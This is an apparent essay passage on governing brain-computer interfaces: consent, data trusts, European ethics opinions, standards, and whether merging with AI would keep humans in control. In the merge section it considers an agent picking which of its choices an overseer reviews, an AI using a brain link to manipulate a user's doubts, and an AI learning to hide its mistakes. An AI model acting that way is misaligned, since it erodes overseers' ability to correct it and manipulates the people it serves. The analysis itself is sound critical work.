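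Her choices can also affect people who never agreed to them, and the harm needn't be as direct as a burn. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Seth, 2024) discusses inequality and wider social effects as well as autonomy. Suppose an implant let healthy lawyers read contracts twice as fast, which none does today. Each lawyer who got one would be making a decision about her own body, but her colleagues would lose clients to her. Once enough lawyers had implants, one who refused would lose her career, even though nobody had forced anyone to get one. More careful consent forms wouldn't prevent this, because the pressure comes from other lawyers' decisions to consent.

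### What groups do better, and what they do to people

Some facts about an implant can be learned only from many wearers. If 2 percent of a model's leads break each year, a wearer who knew only about her own implant would probably not learn of the danger until her lead broke. Among 120 wearers, two or three leads would break in the first year, and someone could warn the rest. A wearer therefore needs experts who collect other people's results, even if she makes the final decision herself. Tu writes that a shared method of assessing implant safety needs independent adjudication and input from participants and caregivers before it can inform formal guidance.

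Groups can also bargain. Suppose a company trains its decoder on recordings from 400 wearers. If one wearer withholds her recordings, the company loses 0.25% of its data and will hardly notice, but if 300 do so together, it loses 75%. None of them could credibly threaten to give up the implant, but they can all stop sharing data, as long as their devices keep working when they do.

The third advantage is protection for people like Paul. Ruth might keep hot drinks away from the arm out of kindness, but Paul can rely on that only if someone other than Ruth sets a minimum standard for arms that move near people.

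The most serious danger is that a majority decides what happens inside someone else's body. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, raised the case of cochlear implants for deaf children in *Ethical Aspects of ICT Implants in the Human Body* (2005). It thought the drive to provide them promoted a particular view of "normality" and paid too little attention to the child's place in the deaf community. In a national vote on the matter, almost all the voters would be hearing people. A state can also use its collective power against those it already treats badly. Global Issues reports that the UN official who presented the Secretary-General's report on neurotechnology and justice in October warned of threats to privacy, free thought and fair trials, particularly for marginalised people.

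Capture is less dramatic and probably more common. A manufacturer can pay someone to attend every committee meeting, while a wearer who needs a carer to get dressed may manage to attend one a year. The Open Knowledge Foundation argues that investors usually fix a technology's direction before anyone speaking for the public joins the discussion. Collective decisions are also slow. When a company finds a security hole, the committee that has to approve the repair may not meet for months.

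Collective control has the greatest advantages when the facts are shared or the harm spreads, and it is most dangerous when people's aims differ. This suggests dividing decisions between individuals and groups, and Europe's ethics advisers tried an early version of this approach.

### The European opinions of 2005 and 2026

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies wrote its opinion when the implant in the news was VeriChip, a radio tag the size of a grain of rice worn under the skin. Guests at the Baja Beach Club, in Spain and the Netherlands, used the tag to pay for drinks. The group also covered brain implants, and much of what it proposed suits them better than the tag.

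The group held that nobody should receive an implant against their wishes or without knowing it, and that anyone who has one can always object to it and have it removed if that is technically possible. People also have a right to have an implant and to keep it private. But the group considered consent necessary, not sufficient. It relied partly on a 2004 judgment by the European Court of Justice, which let the German authorities ban a game of simulated killing in Bonn as an affront to human dignity, although all the players had agreed to take part. By similar reasoning, the group considered an implant unlawful if its only purpose was to speed up entry to public premises.

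The group acknowledged that people invoke "dignity" both to demand respect for a person's choices and to control her for the sake of values they want to impose on her. Its own conclusion about entry tags looks rather like the second use. The ban would barely inconvenience a clubber, who can show a ticket instead, but the same principle could also stop an adult from having an implant that mattered to her.

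Three proposals dealt with control by other people. When an implant makes someone part of a network, the group wanted the whole network examined. It also wanted power over the network to be transparent, so that people know who can access it, retrieve information from it or change it. Xu, the first commercial NEO patient, would then know which hospital staff and Neuracle engineers can reach his decoder, and could object to the right person. That person wouldn't have to listen, but without transparency Xu may not know there is anything to object to.

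The group also wanted a strict ban on using implants to control people's will remotely. The ban would be easy to apply if, for example, an employer deliberately raised a stimulator's current to make staff more compliant, but harder to apply to a clinic that adjusts a stimulator over the internet to treat depression, because treating depression changes what the patient wants. The group listed nerve stimulation for mood in severe depression as an existing medical use and didn't object to it, so it presumably meant to ban control for someone else's ends. The ban also wouldn't cover Ruth's anger after an increase in current, since nobody intended it.

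The group made member states responsible for ensuring that democratic processes decide how implants develop and who has access to them. Medical access should depend on need rather than money. The group would allow enhancement implants only to bring people who wanted it into the normal range, or to improve their health prospects. A healthy woman who wanted to remember her children's early years more clearly would therefore have to go without an implant, even if she could pay for it and it wouldn't obviously harm anybody. This is a fairly pure form of collective control over a body. The group's aim of avoiding a two-class society is a serious reason, but it supports subsidising access or limiting particular uses better than it supports a general prohibition.

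The group expected to review its opinion in three to five years. Its statement on "neuro-AI" appeared 21 years later, on 8 September 2026. Neuro-AI systems combine AI with technology for monitoring or influencing the brain. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the group shifts its focus from the implant to what it calls infrastructures: the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices that collect brain data and reuse it to build and run AI. It argues that governing these infrastructures differs from protecting each person's data.

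The reason is clearest with a brain foundation model, which learns general patterns from many brain recordings and can then perform many tasks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe one, BrainWave, that was trained on over 40,000 hours of recordings, and report that such models can often handle data from people and hospitals not included in their training data. An employer could give a woman a headset and use a model built from other people's recordings to estimate how hard she is concentrating, even if she has always refused to share her brain data. The people who did share may have consented properly, perhaps to help epilepsy research. Data protection law could still limit what the employer does with her signals, but no individual's consent controlled whether anyone built the model.

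ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists the group's five recommendations. The EU should strengthen protection for brain data and the conclusions drawn from it, and ensure that brain foundation models are developed responsibly. It should protect people from disproportionate control when brain data affects important decisions about them. It should also build public capacity to govern these systems and check how well its existing laws fit them.

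Concern with networks has grown from a short passage in 2005 into the main subject of the 2026 advice. The newer advice also extends protection from data to the inferences drawn from them, and raises the question of whether Europe should depend on infrastructure that others control. But none of its five recommendations, as the Austrian portal summarises them, is an outright ban like the one on remote control. The group says that many of the abilities it discusses are still unevenly developed and that governance should be proportionate to them, which may explain the milder tone. The 2026 advice could protect a wearer from systems that she could never have influenced alone, but mainly by strengthening public bodies, whereas the right to have an implant removed gave her something she could use herself.

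The Open Knowledge Foundation, by contrast, opposes special legislation for neurotechnology, because industry lobbyists can shape a new law and because companies also infer mental states from other data. It would rather use competition and consumer law, and ban in advance the uses that people can't realistically refuse, such as monitoring prisoners' brains or students' attention. The European group partly answers the second objection by covering inferences, but only those drawn from brain data. The foundation's bans also seem better suited to a wearer who has no practical way to refuse.

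### Four forms of collective control

Wearers have options between deciding alone and waiting for the European Union, because smaller collective bodies already exist or have been proposed in detail. The newest proposal from wearers is the BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026), a set of recommendations from people who have taken part in trials of implanted BCIs.

| Form | Who decides | What it can compel | How a wearer can object |
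|---|---|---|---|
| BCI Pioneers Coalition | Trial participants, with academics who organise and draft | Nothing, unless a funder, regulator or ethics board adopts its recommendations | Join the discussions, or ignore the result |
| Data trust or cooperative | Trustees, or a board that members elect | Terms for using the members' data | Vote, withdraw her data or take the trustees to court |
| Fiduciary duties built into AI | Designers, within duties that legislators and courts define | The model's behaviour; the company's too, if the duties are law | Complain or sue, probably with expert help |
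| Standards body | Committees of specialists and national representatives | Nothing directly; a great deal once regulators or buyers require the standard | Comment on a draft, if she hears of it in time |

The coalition, which Burkhart cofounded in 2022, published its recommendations on 10 November 2026 after a year of online discussions. Two academics, Amanda van Beinum and Jennifer Chandler, ran the process, but according to the document, participants had the central authority over its content. The recommendations cover 13 areas, from finding out about a trial to care after it ends. Doctors sometimes don't mention trials because they don't want to seem to endorse them, so the coalition asks them to tell people about them and suggests that everyone treat this as information, not advice to enrol. The coalition would also help candidates judge whether a trial is credible, what financial protection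 it offers and what happens afterwards. Newsroom America reports a recommendation that participants be able to see their own brain data whenever they want and share it with their doctors, regardless of any non-disclosure agreement.

People who have lived with an implant know things that few committees do. But members of an online forum for trial participants may differ from those who left a trial early and want nothing more to do with it, and from commercial patients such as Xu. Rita Leggett and Hannah Galvin had the same type of implant and wanted opposite things from it. The coalition recognises that participants and trials differ, and presents its document as a first version that will change as other views come in.

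For now, nobody has to follow it. The coalition hopes for a binding code of practice that ethics boards, funders and regulators could enforce, but such a code could take choices away from the patients it is meant to protect. Suppose it required every trial to fund several years of support, and a small university team couldn't afford that. A man with no other treatment might gladly join without the support, but the code would stop the trial, even though people like him wrote it for his benefit. It would be hard to call the rule unreasonable, though, because if sponsors could ask volunteers to waive support, desperate ones would usually agree and the protection would disappear. The code could allow exceptions that an independent board approves.

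A data trust has leverage over a narrower matter, the terms on which a company may use personal data. In a trust, trustees hold rights over many people's data and must use them for those people's benefit. In a cooperative, the members own the organisation and elect its board. The Open Knowledge Foundation suggests that affected communities own such trusts and help to design and test the technology. The 300 wearers who withheld their recordings could organise this way and let the company train on their data only if it published each decoder's error rate for people with unusual speech, or kept old versions running for longer.

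The trust has power over the company only where the company needs its members' data, and it loses most of that power if the company can buy enough recordings from hospitals in another country. A trust may also be hard to sustain for an implant with 50 wearers, since somebody has to read contracts and check that the company keeps to them. A member who disagrees with the trust's decision can withdraw her recordings only from future training. The trust should therefore ask each member before it licenses her data for a new purpose, and bargain collectively only over the terms.

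Because the wearer cannot check the machine, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose building a fiduciary's duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality into the AI through its training and a "guardian model" architecture, backed by legislation and oversight bodies. Suppose a supermarket pays the maker of a speech implant to mention the supermarket's brand in the replies the implant suggests. The duty of loyalty would forbid this even if the wearer had accepted terms that allowed it. Care would require the implant to check an uncertain sentence before speaking it, and confidentiality would require it to keep what she decided not to say from the company.

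A guardian model has to judge the wearer's interests, which is difficult. If she is furious and wants to send her brother a cruel message, a guardian that blocks it may be protecting her or taking away her voice. Human lawyers advise their clients and then mostly follow instructions. A guardian model should do the same, warning her once and then sending the message. It should refuse only in cases that she or the law has specified in advance. The guardian also needs to be independent of the speech model, because if one company trains both on the same data, the guardian may miss the errors it is meant to catch. An outside body could test it, but then the wearer has to trust that body. A court can't make a model pay damages, so the legal duty has to fall on the company, whatever its engineers build.

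Standards bodies are the least visible of the four and may have the most influence. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national standards bodies vote on a final draft. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Companies can ignore the resulting standard until a regulator or a hospital's purchasing department asks for it, after which ignoring it becomes expensive. Wearers have no vote. The drafters of related international advice often have similar backgrounds. One example is an October 2026 paper on brain data from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It came from data protection officials, privacy and digital specialists, and a second group made up mainly of neurotechnology experts, according to LaCasse in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*.

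Technical standards that appear to help a wearer can also weaken her control. The Open Knowledge Foundation wants open standards so that people can repair their devices and connect them to others. In 2005 the European Group on Ethics warned that unified standards could let outsiders read and change the data in an implant. Both concerns are reasonable, and a good standard can address them by publishing the data format while leaving the access keys with the wearer. Any competent company could then service her implant, but only with her permission.

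The European Brain Council, an association for brain research and care, plans a softer kind of standard, a voluntary Seal of Responsible Neurotechnologies to show ethical commitment beyond what the law requires. International Brain Initiative's *EBC introduces the Seal of Responsible Neurotechnologies* describes a closed pilot in which selected organisations will help to test and refine the criteria. If these include companies that later apply for the seal, they will have helped to set the criteria by which they are judged. The council could reduce that risk by giving wearers places in the pilot. European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) calls for lifelong continuity of care for people with neural prostheses, and the council could make the seal more meaningful by requiring money for that care rather than just a promise.

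### One disputed update

Suppose 200 people use the same speech implant, and its maker releases an update that closes a security hole, replaces the decoder, and starts sending recordings to the company to train later models. Marta, who speaks a strong regional dialect, wants only the security fix, but she has to accept the whole update or none of it.

The old decoder gets 8 words in 100 wrong for everyone. The new one gets 5 wrong for 160 of the wearers but 14 wrong for the other 40, including Marta. If each wearer can try both and choose, the 160 will switch and the 40 won't, and the average falls to 5.6 errors per 100 words. If everyone has to take the new decoder, the average is 6.8. Individual control is better here because one person's choice of decoder doesn't affect how well anyone else's works.

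Individual control works badly for the security hole. Suppose the repair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling an implant. A wearer who leaves the hole open has a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing her implant to an attack. She also adds a 1 in a million chance of loss for each of the other 199 wearers, because an attack could spread from her device to theirs. A wearer who thinks only of herself should refuse the repair. But if all 200 refuse, each faces a risk of about 2.5 in 10,000, two and a half times the risk of the repair. Individual control also works badly for the recordings, because a single refusal gives the company no reason to offer better terms.

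If the 200 wearers decide everything by majority vote, they will probably approve the repair, and they can bargain over the recordings. But they will also adopt the new decoder by 160 votes to 40, and Marta's errors will rise from 8 to 14. The group would still impose the decoder if it added up everyone's gains and losses before voting, because in every hundred words each wearer speaks, the 160 would together avoid 480 errors and the 40 would make 240 more. The majority may not mean Marta any harm, but its vote sets one decoder for all 200 wearers when each could have chosen separately.

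Under a divided scheme, the company would have to offer the parts separately, and different people would decide each one:

| Decision | Who decides | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an unrepaired implant may connect to others | The group, through a regulator or security body | A wearer whose implant needs the network can't really refuse |
| Whether to install the repair | The wearer, who can stay offline instead | She may misjudge the risk |
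| Which decoder to use | The wearer, after trying both | The repair may not work with the old decoder |
| Terms for using recordings | A data trust negotiates; each wearer then opts in or out | Too few may opt in to give the trust leverage |
| How long to maintain the old decoder | The group, with protection for the minority | Somebody has to pay |

The scheme protects the other wearers by controlling the connection rather than Marta's body. If she refuses the repair and stays offline, an attacker can't use her implant to reach theirs. The scheme works only if she can still speak through the implant without a network.

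It also makes the boundary between the parts important. A company that wanted everyone on the new decoder could describe it as a security measure, so an outside engineer should confirm that claim before the group's rule applies. If the old decoder does contain a security flaw, the claim is true and no choice will satisfy everyone. The group also needs to set a rule for emergencies in advance, because a vote during an attack would come too late. It could authorise the security body to disconnect implants from the network for up to three days, without changing their software, and require it to explain its decision afterwards.

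The divided scheme handles the cost of minority choices worst. Suppose keeping the old decoder secure costs 60,000 euros a year. If all 40 wearers who do better with it share the bill, each pays 1,500 euros. If 39 of them give up and switch, Marta owes the whole 60,000 and no longer has a free choice of decoder. If the cost is spread across all 200 wearers, or added to the price of the implant, each pays 300 euros. Her individual choice therefore depends on a collective decision about money, in which the other 160 wearers have an obvious interest in paying nothing. The wearers should settle it before anyone knows whose speech the next decoder will misread.

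## Whether joining with AI would keep humans in control of it

Marta and the other 199 wearers can at least argue with a company about a decoder that does one job. It is less clear how anyone would argue with AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work. Some people building such AI have proposed that humans join with it, an idea known in Silicon Valley as the merge.

*The Merge*, Vance's article in LIFE magazine, describes the merge as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. It presents Noland Arbaugh, the Neuralink patient who plays chess by thought, as a forerunner who would have AI "fused right into his brain". But his implant only lets him move a cursor. The merge would have to connect a person's reasoning with an AI's, and nobody has built a device that does this.

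### The case for merging

Suppose an AI can plan a country's power grid better than any engineer. Leila, the engineer who supervises it, reads its reports, understands a little less of them each year, and eventually approves whatever it proposes. If she were joined to the AI, she could use it in her thinking as she now uses her own memory, and she might notice a bad plan as it formed. The AI would also have no separate goals, because its work would start from her wishes.

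Elon Musk has argued for years that joining with AI would help humans stay in control of it. R&D World reports that Neuralink presents its implants as a way to keep pace with AI, and quotes him saying in 2019 that people would "have the option of merging with AI". He argues that people take in information quickly through their eyes but express it slowly through their fingers and voices, so a faster link would help them keep up. The cortex is far more intelligent than the older brain regions behind hunger and fear, yet much of its activity goes toward satisfying those drives. Musk thinks AI could likewise become a third layer that serves the other two.

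OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, argued in *The Merge*, a 2017 essay, that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so it would be better to have "one team" whose members care about everyone's well-being. He thought superhuman AI was coming unless humanity destroyed itself first, which made a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes the stronger claim that it is hard to imagine how humans will keep their collective grasp on the world without fusing with machines faster.

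Altman later co-founded Merge Labs to build the link. In January 2026, the company announced 252 million dollars of funding from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs* cites a valuation of roughly 850 million. On its hiring page, Merge Labs says its long-term mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence, using molecules instead of electrodes to connect with neurons.

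The founders explained the plan in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain, while today's deepest implants for controlling computers reach a few millimetres. Proteins in the nerve cells would make the cells' activity easier to detect with ultrasound. The first device might rest on the dura, as NEO does, and a later one might sit outside the head. The company will begin with medical trials but wants as many people as possible to use the technology eventually.

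Joining with AI can keep humans in control only if the link between them is fast enough and the human part keeps setting the goals. The link must also be available before the AI it is meant to help control, and enough people must have it.

### How fast the link is

Researchers often measure a brain-controlled cursor by asking someone to select squares on a grid:

B = log₂(N − 1) × (correct − wrong) / t

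Here N is the number of squares, t is the time in seconds and B is the rate in bits per second. On a grid of 1,025 squares, each correct selection counts for 10 bits, so someone who makes one selection a second without errors reaches 10 bits per second.

Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) relays Neuralink's figure that able-bodied people typically manage 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse. A Neuralink participant named Nick passed 10 within his first week. In October, the Russian technology site iXBT.com reported that Neuralink had trained an AI on 50,000 hours of brain signals and that its users could now control a cursor faster than healthy people. Another company, Paradromics, reports in *Think Fast* that its implant exceeded 200 bits per second on a benchmark the company designed.

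| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Mouse, able-bodied user | 8 to 10 |
| Neuralink cursor, one participant | More than 10 |
| Typing at 120 words a minute | About 10 |
| Paradromics implant, company benchmark | More than 200 |
| From the eye to the brain | Nearly 10 million |

The typing figure is based on five characters to a word and about one bit per character, because English text is easy to predict. The Paradromics figure measures how much information the hardware can carry, so it doesn't show that a person could express their wishes 20 times faster than a typist.

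The brain itself may limit how fast a person can exchange information with a machine. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister compared many human activities and found that people think and act at around 10 bits per second, although their senses take in far more. They suggest that a telephone would serve Musk as well as a brain implant.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned the benefit of sending data directly into the brain. People don't need an implant to use the internet, because the eye already sends nearly 10 million bits per second to brain areas that are very good at interpreting them. More data would not make anyone think faster unless the rest of the brain could process it too. Bostrom pointed out that upgrading nearly the whole brain would amount to building an artificial intelligence, which would make the surgery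 unnecessary.

One reply is that these measurements cover only what people deliberately do. A device that read the whole brain might pick up a doubt that Leila had not yet put into words, which could be worth more than faster typing. Zheng and Meister's figures can't rule that out. But if she never chose to send the doubt, the machine has learned something about her rather than received an instruction from her.

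A person can also control something with very few bits. Choosing one plan out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which a mouse can convey in about one second. The hard part is knowing which plan to choose. If Leila's AI agents write 500,000 words of plans and reports in a day, she would need 33 hours to read them at 250 words a minute. A link that made her ten times as fast at judging them, which nobody has shown to be possible, would cut this to a little over three hours. If the agents' output then doubled every year, she would be back to 33 hours in about 3.3 years, since log₂ 10 is about 3.3. Altman warns in his essay that AI progress could be faster than exponential, which would give her even less time.

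### Whose goals the joined system would pursue

Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, describes life with such a link in unusually concrete terms. She joined Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain signals into text without surgery, and hopes AI will become an extension of its user rather than a coworker she struggles to keep up with. In a scene set in 2027, she wears a headband while reading an agent's work. A paragraph annoys her, and Conduit's model turns the annoyance into a request to rewrite it. Later, while making coffee, she briefly thinks about a lunch with a job candidate, and the agent decides to update a chart she might want to show.

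Much of this is attractive, and a good human assistant anticipates wishes too. But she never asked for the chart, and she asked for the new paragraph only in the sense that a model predicted she would. Her irritation became an order before she had considered whether it was fair. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI expects such links to benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. The weaker the signals, the more of the intention the model has to supply, as with the farmer's goat.

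The AI in a hybrid could come to make the decisions because it is faster than the human. Suppose an agent acts on its predictions of what Leila wants 1,000 times a day, and she has time to review only 20 of those choices. Her control then depends heavily on which 20 she sees, and the agent would probably select them. She might not notice that she had lost control, since people readily feel that they caused an action that an AI copilot largely determined.

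Musk's comparison with the cortex is the best answer to this worry, because it shows that a more intelligent part can serve a simpler one for a lifetime. But the cortex and the older brain regions evolved together and die together, so a cortex that neglected hunger would not have lasted long. A company trains an AI separately, and the AI can keep running without its user. Even the cortex sometimes overrides the drives of the older regions, as when people diet, use contraception or go on hunger strike.

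Altman's argument has a similar gap, because being joined doesn't make two parties want the same thing. A tapeworm is joined to its host as closely as any implant could be, and their interests still conflict. Humans and an AI would make a good team only if the AI already cared about people. Altman's essay also contains some evidence against his argument. He writes that he has "a very hard time" resisting the algorithms behind social media feeds and search engines, which are far weaker than the AI he expected.

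A brain link could make an AI with bad goals more dangerous. Nobody can currently write a belief into a brain, but the AI wouldn't need to. It could present an argument to Leila in several ways, observe through the link which version reduced her doubts, and use that version next time. A salesman watches a customer's face for the same reason, but keeping a straight face wouldn't hide Leila's doubts from the link.

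Engineers could reduce this risk by building an implant that can't stimulate the brain and sends out only finished commands. Leila's doubts would then stay private. But the AI would also lose access to the unspoken reactions that were supposed to make the merge better than a keyboard. Some of those reactions could be useful for safety, for instance if an AI stopped whenever its user sensed a mistake. An AI trained to avoid triggering that reaction might make fewer mistakes, or it might learn to make mistakes that people don't notice.

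Bostrom considered a related approach called augmentation, which starts with a being whose motives are already acceptable and makes it more intelligent. This avoids having to specify human values from scratch, but he worried that the being might not keep those motives as it changed. A merge has the same problem, because Leila's values might shift as more of her thinking took place in the machine. Regular periods without the link, like those for members of a hivemind, would help only if she could still think well enough without it to judge whether her values had changed.

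### Whether it would arrive in time, and for whom

The implants of late 2026 restore abilities that people have lost. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. He has used a speech implant independently for two years and works full time. In *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*, Губайловский reports that a participant in a Neuralink trial summoned the AI agent Grok by thought and gave it a task. This matters a great deal to someone who cannot speak, but other people can give an AI agent a task by tapping a phone.

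In November the FDA let Neuralink start what the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains investigational. The trial is for patients, and approval for them would be weak evidence for using the implant in healthy people. Someone with ALS may reasonably accept brain surgery to use a computer, but Leila would risk infection and bleeding to replace a mouse that works. Bostrom predicted twelve years ago that such risks would keep implants from spreading as enhancements any time soon, and so far he has been right.

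Designs that need no surgery would change that calculation. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted a merger of humans and machines for decades, has become an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants people to inhale tiny particles through the nose. Both this approach and Merge Labs' are at an early stage. Merge Labs would probably deliver its proteins by gene therapy, but Core Memory points out that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and that enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Merge Labs co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take many years.

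AI is advancing much faster than brain links. The agent in Bashkansky's 2027 scene has worked by itself for more than a day, and the best agents of 2026 already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person that long. OpenAI expects AI to speed up research on brain links, and it probably will, but it can't shorten a trial that has to check for harm after five years.

Supporters of the merge could ask governments to hold AI back until the link is ready. That would be consistent, but until then the restriction, not the link, would be keeping humans in control. Hyperdimensional argues that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion. If so, supporters can't rely on such limits to gain time. If governments can enforce them for fifteen years without doing too much harm, the merge looks less like the only option.

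The planned number of implants is also small. Social Capital, an investment firm, reports that Neuralink aims for 10,000 implants a year by 2030, at $40,000 to $50,000 each. At that rate, it would take about 270 years to reach one percent of American adults, or roughly 2.7 million people. Production would surely grow if healthy people wanted the device, but for some years only a small group would have it.

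If the link worked, that group could direct powerful AI far better than other people could, so most humans still wouldn't be in control. Supporters can reply that mobile phones also began as an expensive product for a few people, and that Merge Labs wants to reach as many people as possible. But an early lead in phones did not let anyone lock in their power. A government could instead choose a few overseers to join with AI and make them answerable to the public, much as it entrusts nuclear weapons to a few officers. The public would then need a way to check on people whose reasoning it couldn't follow.

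Falling prices would bring a different problem, because people could then be pressured to join. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that entrepreneurs and investors expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains to take advantage of AI. Someone who has to join to keep her job gains little control by doing so.

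She would also depend on her supplier, which might be the only company able to change her implant's software. Musk's companies make both the Neuralink implant and Grok, and OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs and will supply it with AI models. A company that owned both the implant and the AI could decide which AI its customers thought with. Letting wearers connect any AI they liked would limit that power, but they would still need some way to judge an AI that was already helping them think.

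### A proposal for mutual regulation

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that people and AI are already joined, without implants. AI selects what people read, frames their options and drafts their explanations, so it has often shaped a person's judgement before they consciously weigh its advice. They conclude that safety has to come from "co-regulation", in which the person and the AI limit each other, and cannot come from constraining AI as an outside system.

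People would remain responsible for goals and values, while the AI searched for patterns and explored alternatives. The AI would show its sources where possible and how uncertain it was, make it easy to compare views, and prompt people to check when the stakes were high. This is meant to prevent "cognitive surrender", or handing over one's judgement without thinking about it.

The research that Gutoreva and colleagues cite gives good evidence that people accept automated recommendations too readily and that working with AI can measurably change their judgements. Someone's approval of an AI is therefore weak evidence that it is behaving well if the same AI has shaped their opinion of it. This would apply even more strongly to Leila. But Gutoreva and colleagues did not test co-regulation. They acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework and that it draws mainly on chatbots,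 so it may not hold for agents that carry out long tasks.

It is also hard to measure who is regulating whom. They suggest using the mutual information between a person's decisions and the AI's, the quantity that Jiang and colleagues calculated for BrainNet. But mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't show whether the AI follows Leila or she follows the AI. A better test would be to change the AI's advice at random and see how often her decision changes with it.

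They note that even the right amount of delegation can go badly. Suppose an AI is right in 60 cases out of 100 and Leila is right in the other 40. If she delegates the 60 that the AI gets right, all 100 decisions are correct. If she delegates 60 at random, only 52 are correct on average, fewer than the 60 she would get by delegating all 100. She needs to know when the AI is better, and she may lose that knowledge as she stops practising.

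Their case against outside control is the weakest part of their argument. They argue that human supervision fails when agents work through long tasks and that better design can't fix this, citing a 2024 article in *Science* by Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. But those researchers wanted governments to stop developers from building the most dangerous of these agents, which is an outside constraint. Co-regulation also needs a person to do half of the regulating, so it does little to control an agent that runs on a server with no user. Where there is a user, the proposed design rules seem sensible and could be useful long before anyone merges with AI.

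### Companies and states as hybrids

Some writers think humans have already lost control to another kind of hybrid. In an essay for *Possible Minds* (2019), the computer scientist Daniel Hillis describes companies and states as superintelligences made of people and the information technology that coordinates them. They can know and do more than any individual, and he argues that they have goals of their own, which can differ from their creators' goals.

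A bank might use a program to score loan applicants. The loan officer is not allowed to lend to anyone who scores below 600. Her manager has to meet a target for unpaid loans, which the directors set to satisfy investors. The bank could then turn away a nurse even though the officer, the manager and the directors would all have lent to her. This resembles List and Pettit's robot, which could cross a bridge even though most of the group opposed crossing.

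The example is a problem for supporters of the merge, because the bank has people at every level and still did something none of them wanted. Including people in a system is therefore not enough to keep its goals human. It matters more whether someone in the system can see what is happening and change it.

People still have some control over the bank. No single person decides every loan, but the directors could lower the cut-off tomorrow, and a court could order them to. Many organisations also have an owner or leader with far more control than the other members. So a system that seems beyond human control may be controlled by only a few people.

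The comparison with an implanted person fails in other ways. The loan officer sees the score before she acts on it. She can object, keep a copy, resign or talk to a journalist, and she can leave the system behind when she goes home. An implant that changed her mood might affect her decision before she knew there was anything to object to, and it would still be in her body after work. The bank also has no feelings or private thoughts to protect. A regulator can search its files and break it up without its consent, but having part of her thinking happen in a machine should not expose a person to the same treatment.

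Organisations offer one reason for hope. Auditors, courts, voters and competitors restrain companies that are far more capable than any individual, without joining anyone's mind to anything. These restraints work partly because companies need people, who can refuse an order, strike or leak a document. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions will have less reason to serve human interests as AI replaces the people they depend on. A bank with three directors and a thousand AI agents would still be a hybrid in Hillis's sense, but it would have no loan officer to object to its decisions.
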